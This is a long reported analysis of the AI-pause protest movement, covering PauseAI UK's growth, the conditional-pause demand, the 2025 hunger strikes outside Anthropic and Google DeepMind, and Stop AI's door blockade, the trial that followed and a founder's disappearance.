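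PauseAI UK's most hopeful scenario ends with a million people in Westminster. If attendance doubles every seven months, growing from 300 marchers to a million would take almost seven years, until late 2032. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* compared this kind of growth with a forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project that AI will outperform top human experts by about February 2029. On the seven-month trend, a march that month would draw about 10,600 people. PauseAI UK also expects a serious but survivable AI disaster to draw large crowds, and wants an organisation ready when that happens.

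### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race asks for less than PauseAI does. PauseAI wants a worldwide pause under an international agency, which would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Trazzi's campaign wants the head of each major lab to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", in the wording Sloan gives.

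The demand for a conditional pause is clever because it removes the labs' best excuse for continuing. Executives who say they are worried about AI usually add that stopping alone would only let a competitor take the lead. Under a conditional pause, no company has to stop alone, so a chief executive who refuses needs another reason.

It also appeals to people who dislike protests against AI in general. Sloan would not have joined a march about "AI BAD", but he admired a movement with a specific goal that companies could conceivably meet. He has worked with language models for ten years and does not want to ban them. He thinks the existing ones would keep businesses and researchers busy for decades. He also argues that supporters do not need to believe in extinction, because a pause would prove that humanity can still make choices about a powerful technology even if the danger is smaller than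 the most worried people imagine.

But every major lab could make this promise without any of them having to stop. Each has to stop only once all the others have, so while two or more are still working, none has broken its promise. The promise only rules out one lab carrying on after all the others have stopped. To bring about a pause, the labs would also need a common starting date, or somebody with the authority to set one. And a single major lab that refused, in China for example, would release all the others.

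The word "credibly" matters because a lab that secretly kept training while its rivals paused would gain an enormous advantage, so its own announcement that it had stopped would be weak evidence. In a post that Sloan quotes, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said that a credible slowdown would need systems for checking that other developers had really stopped and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead. If those systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

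Sloan thinks this is close in spirit to the marchers' demand, and he is right. But it is an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and it depends on tools that the institute was still proposing to help build. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause in principle.

Outsiders could verify some parts of a pause. Frontier developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, and PauseAI UK argues that the supply chain for these is centralised enough to make a global agreement enforceable, though it leaves the details to MIRI and other groups. An inspector could probably tell from its electricity use whether a large data centre was operating. It would be harder to tell whether the centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, because the same chips can do both. Developers can also make some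 improvements without a giant training run, by letting an existing model compute for longer on each question or by using far fewer machines to look for better algorithms.

Competing labs would hardly accept each other's word on any of this, or welcome each other's inspectors. Verification would almost certainly fall to governments or an international body with the right to enter the labs, and by then the voluntary promise would have become something like the treaty that PauseAI wants. Leading to such a treaty may be the promise's real use, and PauseAI itself describes public support from chief executives as a first step towards binding international regulation.

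### Allies with other grievances

Most of the larger protests of 2026 were joint efforts. Transformer reports that Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. KQED describes the founders of Irreplaceable, an American group, as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among its partners. QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, is also an ally of the marchers.

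These groups add numbers and reach people who don't follow AI news. In the week of the February march, Anthropic was in a very public dispute with the Pentagon, and Transformer's reporter expected everyone to bring it up, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it. Some had come because of data centres and water, others because of art or children's safety. PauseAI UK thinks that worries about jobs and autonomous weapons can be a "stepping stone" to worrying about extinction. That is plausible, but the group offers no figures on how many people come to worry about extinction this way.

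By December, the organisers hardly mentioned extinction. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage as grievances, but not extinction. Royle met some of the 35 people who had come by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre. A local councillor was worried about its water use after a drought. Another speaker attacked a planned data centre in a part of London that badly needs housing. Mills quotes a placard that still read "Stop AI before it stops us".

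Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the February crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". Their agreement is limited. A pause on new frontier models would leave existing ones running, so it would do little for an illustrator whose pictures are already in the training data. If today's models can keep businesses busy for decades, as Sloan thinks, companies will still want data centres. The Devon campaigners would win if the developer built in another country, but that would not change the risk of extinction. A citizens' assembly might also vote against a pause.

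PauseAI UK knows it will be tempted to water down its message and regards its name as a safeguard, because the name contains its main demand. But the name can only serve this purpose at protests that PauseAI helps to run, and Mills lists only Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as organisers of the December march.

Irreplaceable has tried to combine warnings about extinction with other objections to AI. On its page, it quotes AI researchers and executives on the danger of extinction or loss of control, and accuses the same industry of destroying jobs, harming the climate and spying on communities. It compares the walkout to the rally of 12 June 1982, when a million people in New York called for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The freeze campaign is also a good precedent for the conditional pause, because it asked both superpowers to stop together. But outside OpenAI on 20 October, the signs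 that KQED quoted were about water and the power of big technology companies.

### How the marches were received

Marchers who wrote about the protests mostly enjoyed them. Sloan found the July crowd "goofy and polite" and loved the marching band. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer described the mood in February as thoughtful and not hostile to technology. Transformer interviewed a picture-book maker who had spent six hours on a flag, and Callum Burns-Curd, a computing graduate who doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but found their progress alarming. Nothing in these accounts suggests that marching was a psychological burden. However, people who had a miserable time may be less likely to write about it, and how someone feels during a few hours in a crowd is weak evidence of how they feel at home.

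One dissatisfied marcher, sayyesdono, had the opposite objection to most critics, complaining in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that speakers who presented AI as a world-changing technology were repeating the industry's own hype.

Conservative writers were more inclined to mock the protests. Evans, in the *Spectator*, made fun of the free food and the claim to be making history. Eastman, on the American site Legal Insurrection, called the September protests "manufactured AI panic" and put "protests" in quotation marks. The T-shirts and robots in her headline show that somebody spent money, and Sloan had also wondered who paid for the marching band. But most campaigns buy props, and buying them does not make the protesters' fear insincere.

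The organisers do not seem to have answered Eastman directly. A few days earlier, however, Miller had responded to a similar suspicion that the warnings were a marketing ploy by AI companies. He told Foot that it was "totally understandable" for people to think so, but that many leading scientists took the risk seriously and he wished it were a hoax. The British chapter's finances also count against the idea that the movement was manufactured. In mid-2026, when the chapter's funding was about to run out, a public appeal had raised about £5,000. These finances are not evidence of who paid for the San Francisco marches, which other people organised.

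### Whether protest helps or harms AI safety

People who work on AI safety have argued about PauseAI since its early days, and some of its sharpest critics share its fears. They argue that protest has worked best against plain injustices, such as denying people the vote, whereas AI safety is a complicated technical problem. They note that environmentalists had scientific support and still spent decades fighting nuclear power, which could have cut carbon emissions. They think a few respected experts inside governments, think tanks and labs can achieve more than a crowd of protesters, but that officials will stop listening to these experts if they associate them with slogans.

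People who join the protests for other causes can add to the problem. At a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024, one participant thought the best speaker by far was a woman who condemned AI companies over violence against Palestinians, because she knew how to move a crowd, unlike the people who had come about extinction.

PauseAI's defenders answer that experts gave good warnings about pandemics for years before Covid, and governments largely ignored them because political pressure was missing. They also think a pause is a simple enough idea that a loud campaign won't distort it, since voters don't need to understand alignment to see that building something cleverer than themselves might be dangerous. They add that a campaign will stay small if it admits only well-informed people who agree with one another.

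Other critics object to the pause itself. Some think it is too early for one. Some fear that a pause would restrain the large labs, which governments can at least watch, while independent researchers kept finding more efficient methods. They also expect that governments will need powerful AI to defend against people who misuse it.

Even people willing to protest can disagree about how much danger would justify stopping. In one exchange in 2024, a PauseAI campaigner would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of models. Another commenter replied that, with 8 billion people alive, this meant 800,000 expected deaths per model, and called that wild. Someone else, who had once joined a protest against Meta and was unsure whether that had been wise, would support a pause only if the chance of doom was above one in three, more than 3,000 times the campaigner's threshold.

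The limited evidence on access favours the protesters. PauseAI UK got more than 60 politicians to sign its August 2025 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK draws attention to the timing, but *Time* had also reported the lapse, and Google may have had its own reasons. In February 2026, Russell and Brando Benifei, a leading author of the EU's AI Act, spoke at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament.

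So lawful protest has not shut PauseAI out of politics, but its organisers do not depend on a frontier lab for their salary or for access to its models. A young safety researcher who hopes to work at a lab has more to lose by being photographed at a protest outside its office. Nobody appears to have measured whether labs penalise applicants for protesting.

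## The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, at least four men fasted in public because they feared that AI would kill everyone. One sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, two outside Google DeepMind's in London, and a fourth livestreamed his fast from Bengaluru, India.

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old father of two, began his hunger strike on 1 September. He had owned a jewellery business in Florida and, according to *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about AI. In 2022 he had gone about two weeks without food in Miami to demand action on climate change. He was a co-founder of Stop AI and was awaiting trial over a protest at OpenAI, but Morgan reports that he had left the group in August amid internal disputes. The fast was therefore his own project, although he was still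 recommending Stop AI's website in *Day 16 hunger strike, Guido Reichstader interviewed*.

### Michaël Trazzi's path from research to protest

Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old from Saint-Cloud, near Paris, worked on AI safety and alignment for three years before turning to films and interviews about the subject through his own company, The Inside View. According to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*, he studied computer science and AI in Paris and then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. In a Business Insider essay, available from technewsforg33ks as *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), he said that AI systems "weren't particularly dangerous" in 2019. By 2025 he feared that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were getting close to being dangerous.

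A few hours before he started his own fast outside Google DeepMind on 5 September, Trazzi defended Reichstadter's choice of target in a comment on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. He thought Anthropic's better reputation for safety than its rivals, which made it seem an odd target, was a reason to pick it. He argued that many of its employees cared about safety and would debate among themselves about a man on hunger strike at the entrance. He also thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had talked so much about the risks that he would look inconsistent if he acted against the strike. Trazzi predicted that strikes would follow outside other labs.

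Denys Sheremet joined him two days later from Amsterdam, where he had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had decided "the main problem is not technical". He thought the problem was that companies were trying to build human-level AI as fast as they could. Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, began his fast in Bengaluru around the middle of the month.

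### How long they fasted

| Striker | Place | Dates in 2025 | Length | Why he stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | From 1 September | 30 days | Unclear; Amodei had not met him |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | 5 to 11 September | 7 days | He fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | 7 to 23 September | 16 days | He had planned on one to three weeks |
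| Samuel Shadrach | Bengaluru, on YouTube | From mid-September | At least 13 days; he planned at least 18 | Unclear |

Trazzi's hunger strike lasted about a week. He called 9 September his fifth day, and The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) quotes the post in which he ended the strike that Thursday, 11 September. Some coverage gives the impression that he lasted much longer. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*, published after Sheremet had finished, counts Trazzi among the strikers and doesn't mention that he had stopped.

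Reichstadter had said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, but he stopped after 30 days without a meeting. In the lines Morgan quotes from his closing statement, Reichstadter condemns the companies and the "corrupt and inept governments" that protect them, but does not explain why he stopped then.

### What they asked for

Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and repair the harm they had already done. He also wanted the company to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and he wanted Amodei to meet him and explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Reichstadter, like Trazzi, was asking for a halt only if other companies paused too, but his own statement sets no conditions. The meeting was the only demand Amodei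 could have granted quickly, since Anthropic could hardly have done the rest and remained an AI company.

Trazzi asked for much less. In an open letter, he asked Demis Hassabis to publicly promise a conditional pause in developing frontier models, which later became the demand of Trazzi's marches. He wanted the pause to cover the major Chinese companies as well as the Western ones. He told Waite he had looked for something that would make the world better and which Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

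He also complained that many people had misunderstood him. Some reports said he had asked DeepMind to stop *releasing* new models, which was different from his actual demand. A lab that stopped releasing models could still train stronger ones in private, and the strikers feared superintelligence even if it was never released.

People in AI safety disagreed about whether Trazzi's demand was worth a hunger strike. A critic pointed out that the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the US government made them, and suggested asking Hassabis to lobby the government instead. Others, including one who was sceptical of hunger strikes, thought the demand was clever for that very reason, because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by agreeing and campaigners would get a big publicity win.

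Shadrach wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research, which no company could have given him.

### What the fasts did to them

By the eighth day, Reichstadter was sitting hunched in the seat of a wheeled walking frame, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. On his fourth day, Trazzi told Waite that he was hungry and "somewhat tired", and that even climbing stairs wore him out, but that the support he was getting energised him. Around the same time, he wrote that medics near King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency and that he thought the strikes were relatively safe at their current length, but he fainted within days.

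The strikers seem to have had little medical supervision. Apart from the two doctors who advised Trazzi to stop, they appear to have relied on their own research and on one another. Shadrach said he had planned for emergencies. Neither Morgan nor The San Francisco Standard mentions a doctor looking after Reichstadter, and the Standard's reporter watched him give Sheremet nutritional advice over video.

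The strikers said more about their physical health than their mental health. In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, Shadrach described his mental health as "manageable" and asked readers not to press him for details. He also told one reader that his life was "already clearly worse" because of the fast. ThePrint reports that he later posted that nutrient deficiencies were "probably wrecking me" and, after describing a dream about Elon Musk, that "Reality is disappointing." These remarks are poor evidence of how believing in extinction risk affects people, because fasting itself lowers mood and concentration.

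Reichstadter talked mostly about duty. In the day 16 interview he said that he couldn't live with himself if he did not do everything in his power "to ensure there's a world for my children". A week earlier he had told Wilkins, in *Defiance AI-o*, that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". The strikers' relatives seem to have said little in public. They may have had little influence, at least in Bengaluru, where Shadrach announced that he would make anyone who physically stopped him regret it, including family and friends.

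### Passers-by, employees and the two companies

Strangers were often kind. A construction worker from Anthropic's building gave Reichstadter a bottle of water. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, came to sit with him and said she might start a fast herself. In London, a student called Adil told Waite that he walked past Google every day and had never seen anyone protest there. He found the strike "really shocking and interesting". One X user told the strikers to hold their breath and stomp their feet "like a boomer protesting the internet". ThePrint found that most of the comments on Shadrach's videos were about his health rather than AI.

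Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk to Trazzi and Sheremet, and one part-time researcher came out to ask about the protest while Waite was there. Many more employees walked past with their eyes on the floor. Trazzi later wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". Some people at DeepMind were already very worried about extinction, so the strike may have received their support without persuading anyone.

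Neither company responded, according to Morgan. Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in Anthropic's lobby on the first day. Trazzi said a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter and that "we can assume he's now read it". PauseAI says Hassabis supports a pause in principle, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted any such support.

### The argument over the tactic

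Hunger strikers traditionally put pressure on an opponent who does not want to be responsible for a death. This worked badly for the AI strikers because Shadrach had ruled out fasting to death and Sheremet had announced a time limit, so a company could wait for them to stop. Critics argued that a striker who was prepared to die would have been no better placed, because the company should still ignore him and the movement would lose someone who could have done more good alive.

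Supporters answered that the strikes were meant for the public. A reader of Shadrach's post called his fast "a costly signal", meaning that few people would put themselves through it for a belief they did not hold. Such a signal is useful to a movement whose opponents often dismiss its warnings as hype. The strikers also thought that someone had to behave as though the danger were real. "We are in an emergency," Reichstadter wrote. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Listeners may reasonably doubt the sincerity of people who say that everyone may die in a few years and then go to work as usual.

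Reichstadter compared his approach to the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where, he said, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren and the country changed its mind. The comparison is weak because people could see what was wrong from pictures of police turning dogs and fire hoses on children, but they couldn't tell from seeing Reichstadter in his chair whether his fear of AI was justified.

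Other critics thought the strikes were harmful as well as useless. Reichstadter's statement also appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. One commenter there, under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, thought the fast was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post to the moderators because attention might encourage others to copy the fast. Another had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests, was about 90% confident that they work, and thought effective altruists were too quick to dismiss protest, but was very uncertain about hunger strikes, which are quite unlike the protests in that research. Elsewhere, someone worried that suicidal people would use extinction risk to justify dying when they needed help, which would be a danger even if the strikers were entirely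 right about AI.

PauseAI discourages hunger strikes, although its code of conduct for protesters has no rule against them. The code does ask protesters to create a "more empowering and hopeful atmosphere", which is hard to do on a hunger strike. The organisation had also fallen out with Reichstadter long before his hunger strike. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had "kicked out" Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

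### What came of the strikes

Business Insider, Futurism, The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News all covered the strikes, though only four people took part. Some of the coverage was mocking. The Telegraph's headline, which ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) reproduces, was "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". But the article also reported that Hassabis and other technology leaders had themselves warned about powerful AI, so it helped spread the strikers' main argument despite the unfriendly headline.

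During the strike, Trazzi told a critic that he would be happy to discuss at the end of the year whether it had done any good. He replied in January 2026 with a 22-minute documentary, which he called "the best follow-up I could give" in his post *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026). Trazzi was one of the strikers, so his film is not an independent assessment, and most of what he cites in the post is publicity.

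The better evidence in his favour came two months later, when about 200 people joined the first of his marches in San Francisco. They asked every major lab for the promise he had sought from Hassabis. He might have organised marches anyway, but the strike had given him a public profile and a demand he had already tried out on journalists and sceptics. The marches also let people support that demand for an afternoon without harming their health.

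Imitators did follow, as the commenter had feared. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi, Sheremet came to join Trazzi, and Shadrach followed all three. The strikers saw this as success. When Waite asked whether more people would put their bodies or their freedom at risk, Trazzi said, "That's the goal." But Trazzi collapsed after a week, and none of the four got what they had asked for.

On 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender began posting daily updates from a new hunger strike outside Anthropic, this time against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that several people joined Callender in skipping Thanksgiving dinner. Callender demanded that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty, but meeting any one of eight conditions would end the strike,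 according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Another demand was for a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would cost Anthropic far less than a treaty campaign. Few campaigners seem eager to follow Callender, and in December Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, still saw a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

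## Stop AI: blockades, a criminal trial and a founder's disappearance

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law openly and PauseAI did not allow it. Kirchner and other early members had met on PauseAI's Discord chat server. The Atlantic reported in December 2025 that they had come to think PauseAI's polite approach was too weak. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she expelled the founders. Both sides say the split was over breaking the law.

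Kirchner, who was 27 when he disappeared, had moved from Seattle, where he worked as an electrical engineering technician and studied neuroscience. In a 2024 press release quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, he argued that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public, and that stopping the technology altogether was not radical either. Reichstadter had more experience of protest. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's overturning of Roe v. Wade. Morgan quotes him saying "Civil resistance works" in a video he made there.

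Stop AI was small, with four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a count cited by Techdirt. Several of them once shared a house in West Oakland.

### What they took from Gene Sharp

Stop AI consulted the work of Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who catalogued 198 methods of non-violent action in 1973. Sharp sorted them into protest and persuasion (such as marches and petitions), non-cooperation (such as strikes and boycotts) and intervention. PauseAI keeps to protest and persuasion. The Atlantic picked out three methods of intervention that suited Stop AI: sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction", in which protesters use their bodies as a barrier, and "seeking imprisonment", in which going to jail is part of the protest.

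Sharp's theory was that the powerful depend on other people's cooperation and weaken when enough people withdraw it. This was awkward for Stop AI, whose members could obstruct OpenAI but had no cooperation to withdraw, because they did not work for the company or supply it with anything.

In an undated proposal that cites events from late 2024, Stop AI described two routes to a ban, one of which was mass protest. The group relied on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which it took to show that peaceful movements usually succeed in overthrowing a tyrannical government once 3.5% of the population takes part, or about 12 million people in the United States. The research was about toppling governments, not changing technology policy, but Stop AI applied it to its own campaign by calling the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI.

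The other route was for a small group to barricade offices and data centres repeatedly, which Stop AI wrote could "very easily" stop the most advanced AI. It pointed to Just Stop Oil, a British campaign that blocked roads and whose demand for no new oil and gas licences became government policy, although the blockades may not have been the reason. On the risk of arrest, Stop AI wrote that "our criminal records doesn't matter if we're all dead". It also promised that it would "never turn violent" and would condemn anyone who did.

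### A permanent ban and blunter slogans

PauseAI wants developers to wait until they can build more powerful systems safely. Stop AI argued that no experiment could prove that a system smarter than people would stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. It wanted every member of a proposed federal AI agency to believe that controlling such a system is impossible.

Its demands went well beyond superintelligence. It wanted governments to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to ban any neural network trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. To allow for better algorithms, the limit would then fall to 10^12, ten trillion times lower. The lower limit looks like a mistake. Stop AI compared it with IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 × 10^12 operations *per second*, but the limit would apply to an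 entire training run. Even LeNet-5, a network built in 1998 to read handwritten digits, would have exceeded it. Training LeNet-5 took roughly 2.5 million operations per image, on 60,000 images, 20 times over, or about 3 × 10^12 operations. Stop AI accepted that phasing out such systems too quickly could bring down infrastructure, but thought that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

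The slogans were blunter still. In a press release for a blockade in October 2024, Stop AI warned that OpenAI was building something smarter than humans and "it is going to kill us all!", according to The Atlantic. Stop AI (2025) used the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" in a press release for a protest that April, and a later flyer read "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" PauseAI tells its members not to claim that death is certain. Stop AI was more careful in parts of its proposal than on its flyers. It conceded there that it might be wrong about how soon the danger would arrive, and wrote of "a real chance" of extinction.

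### The blockades and the subpoena

Reichstadter said the blockades of OpenAI's doors in San Francisco ran from October 2024 to February 2025. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* describes the best documented one, on Saturday 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed for the weekend. "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company," Kirchner announced through a bullhorn. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He threaded a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, then sat down in front of it with others.

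OpenAI called the police anyway. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), the officers told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police cited them, and someone cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn with misdemeanours. Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. All three readily admitted what they had done and wanted a trial to publicise their cause. Stop AI said it would be the first trial in which "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI.

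In early November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr on stage at a San Francisco theatre when a member of the defence team walked up and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. This got more national news coverage than the blockades ever had. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the judge who would hear the trial, and the court quashed the subpoena in December.

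Reichstadter went back to OpenAI, where police arrested him on 4 December for allegedly violating a court order to stay away. A day later he was still in jail without bond. It is unclear whether he still belonged to Stop AI. KQED called him a member at the time, and a local report on Kaufmyn's trial described him as affiliated with the group, but Goldman quotes an April 2026 post in which Stop AI said it had removed both him and Kirchner in 2025.

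### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove six things, each more likely than not:

1. she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
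3. what she did created no greater danger than the one she avoided;
4. she actually believed that it was necessary;
5. a reasonable person in her position would have believed so too;
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Kaufmyn had little trouble meeting the third, fourth and sixth requirements. A padlock posed less danger than human extinction, few people doubted her sincerity, and she had not built any AI. At a press conference in November 2025 she said the defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" and had acted "with heavy hearts and fear".

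The first element was harder to prove, because an emergency normally means something about to happen, and a court would consider three years a long time. The fifth depended on experts, and Stop AI had Altman's own remark that the worst case was "lights out for all of us" and Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of the chance that AI wipes people out. But a reasonable person would have to believe both that AI is dangerous and that chaining the door was necessary. The office was empty that day and the chain did not last, so it is hard to see what harm the blockade could have directly prevented.

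The second element was probably the weakest. The police had offered Kaufmyn a lawful place to protest a few feet away, and PauseAI's members were lobbying politicians legally. Kaufmyn could reply that lawful protest was not working fast enough, but judges have rarely accepted that argument from political protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the defence for people who had disrupted a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador. The court reasoned that such protests were unlikely to prevent the harm by themselves and that citizens could always petition Congress instead. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but its reasoning applies closely to the OpenAI blockade.

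The necessity defence was useful to Stop AI even if it was unlikely to win. If the judge allowed it, the jury would hear evidence about extinction and not only about a padlock. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days with the defence and fewer without it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). "If we get the necessity defense," she said, "it is more than appropriate" to call Altman as a witness.

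Kaufmyn got part of what she wanted, since at least one prominent researcher, Stuart Russell, testified as an expert witness. The press reports do not establish whether Judge Michael Begert told the jurors that they could acquit on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that the jurors considered that argument. The District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity. If Begert refused to give the instruction, even jurors who fully accepted Russell's testimony would have had to convict, because Kaufmyn hardly disputed the facts.

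### Kaufmyn's conviction and sentence

In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) follows the prosecutors in describing the last count as refusing to disperse "during a riot". That sounds more violent than the evidence, which showed people sitting in front of a door. The offence also covers staying at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave.

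District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office did not identify anyone who had been in danger, though a chained exit could be hazardous to anyone inside.

Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan said Kaufmyn would serve seven of them, because each day in custody counts as two. Kaufmyn also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge. Mishaan also said that Begert had dismissed the conviction for interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". The law on that offence exempts constitutionally protected activity, which may explain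 the dismissal.

Kaufmyn's sentence began on 14 August 2026, when she was 69. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which interviewed her by phone from jail, introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. She may well be the first person sentenced to jail for it, but Reichstadter was jailed over his protests eight months earlier, while awaiting trial. The programme also listed interfering with a business among the offences she was in jail for, which contradicts Mishaan's account.

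The punishment was much lighter than the year Kaufmyn could have faced, and lighter than the 30 days she had guessed. Before the trial she had said she was "not worried at all". The verdict upset her more than the sentence. After Russell's testimony, she had not expected the jury to convict her on every count, and she told reporters the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans".

She had hoped that jail would spread the message, and it did bring coverage from abroad and a national broadcast. Gazetteer SF had been the only outlet at her press conference on the first morning of the trial. About 20 supporters had also come, roughly Stop AI's total membership in early counts.

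### The week of 16 November 2025

Kirchner, one of the three defendants, had been missing for months by the time of the trial. Nearly everything known about the week he vanished comes from his former colleagues, who spoke to reporters and issued a public statement. He has not given his own account, and no court has ruled on their accusations.

Stop AI had elected Matthew Hall as its leader on 28 October. Hall and others were uneasy about the gloomy messages that Kirchner preferred. On Sunday 16 November they met to plan a demonstration. Hall and Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that Kirchner argued with the others over its wording, that the meeting fell apart, and that he left saying he would carry out his idea alone. That evening, according to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he worried about what Kirchner might do with it, and he alleges that Kirchner then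 punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this but went with Hall to hospital, where staff checked Hall for concussion. The discharge form Hall showed the magazine is good evidence that he sought treatment, but it does not establish who hurt him.

According to City Journal, Kirchner assaulted a member who would not let him buy a weapon with the group's funds. Stop AI's statement, as quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, said that he had wanted "access to funds" and mentioned a weapon only separately, as something he might later obtain.

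Hall said that on Monday Kirchner was apologetic but exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and recalled him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of it. Stop AI expelled him over the alleged assault and handled the matter privately for a few days. Members were still in touch with him on Thursday evening and did not think he was an immediate threat.

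Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due in court that day over the blockade. Reichstadter told reporters on the courthouse steps that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" for his children's future (Levy, 2025, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*). Kirchner did not appear, and Judge Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. Members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. They called the police again and warned the big AI companies that they did not know where he was.

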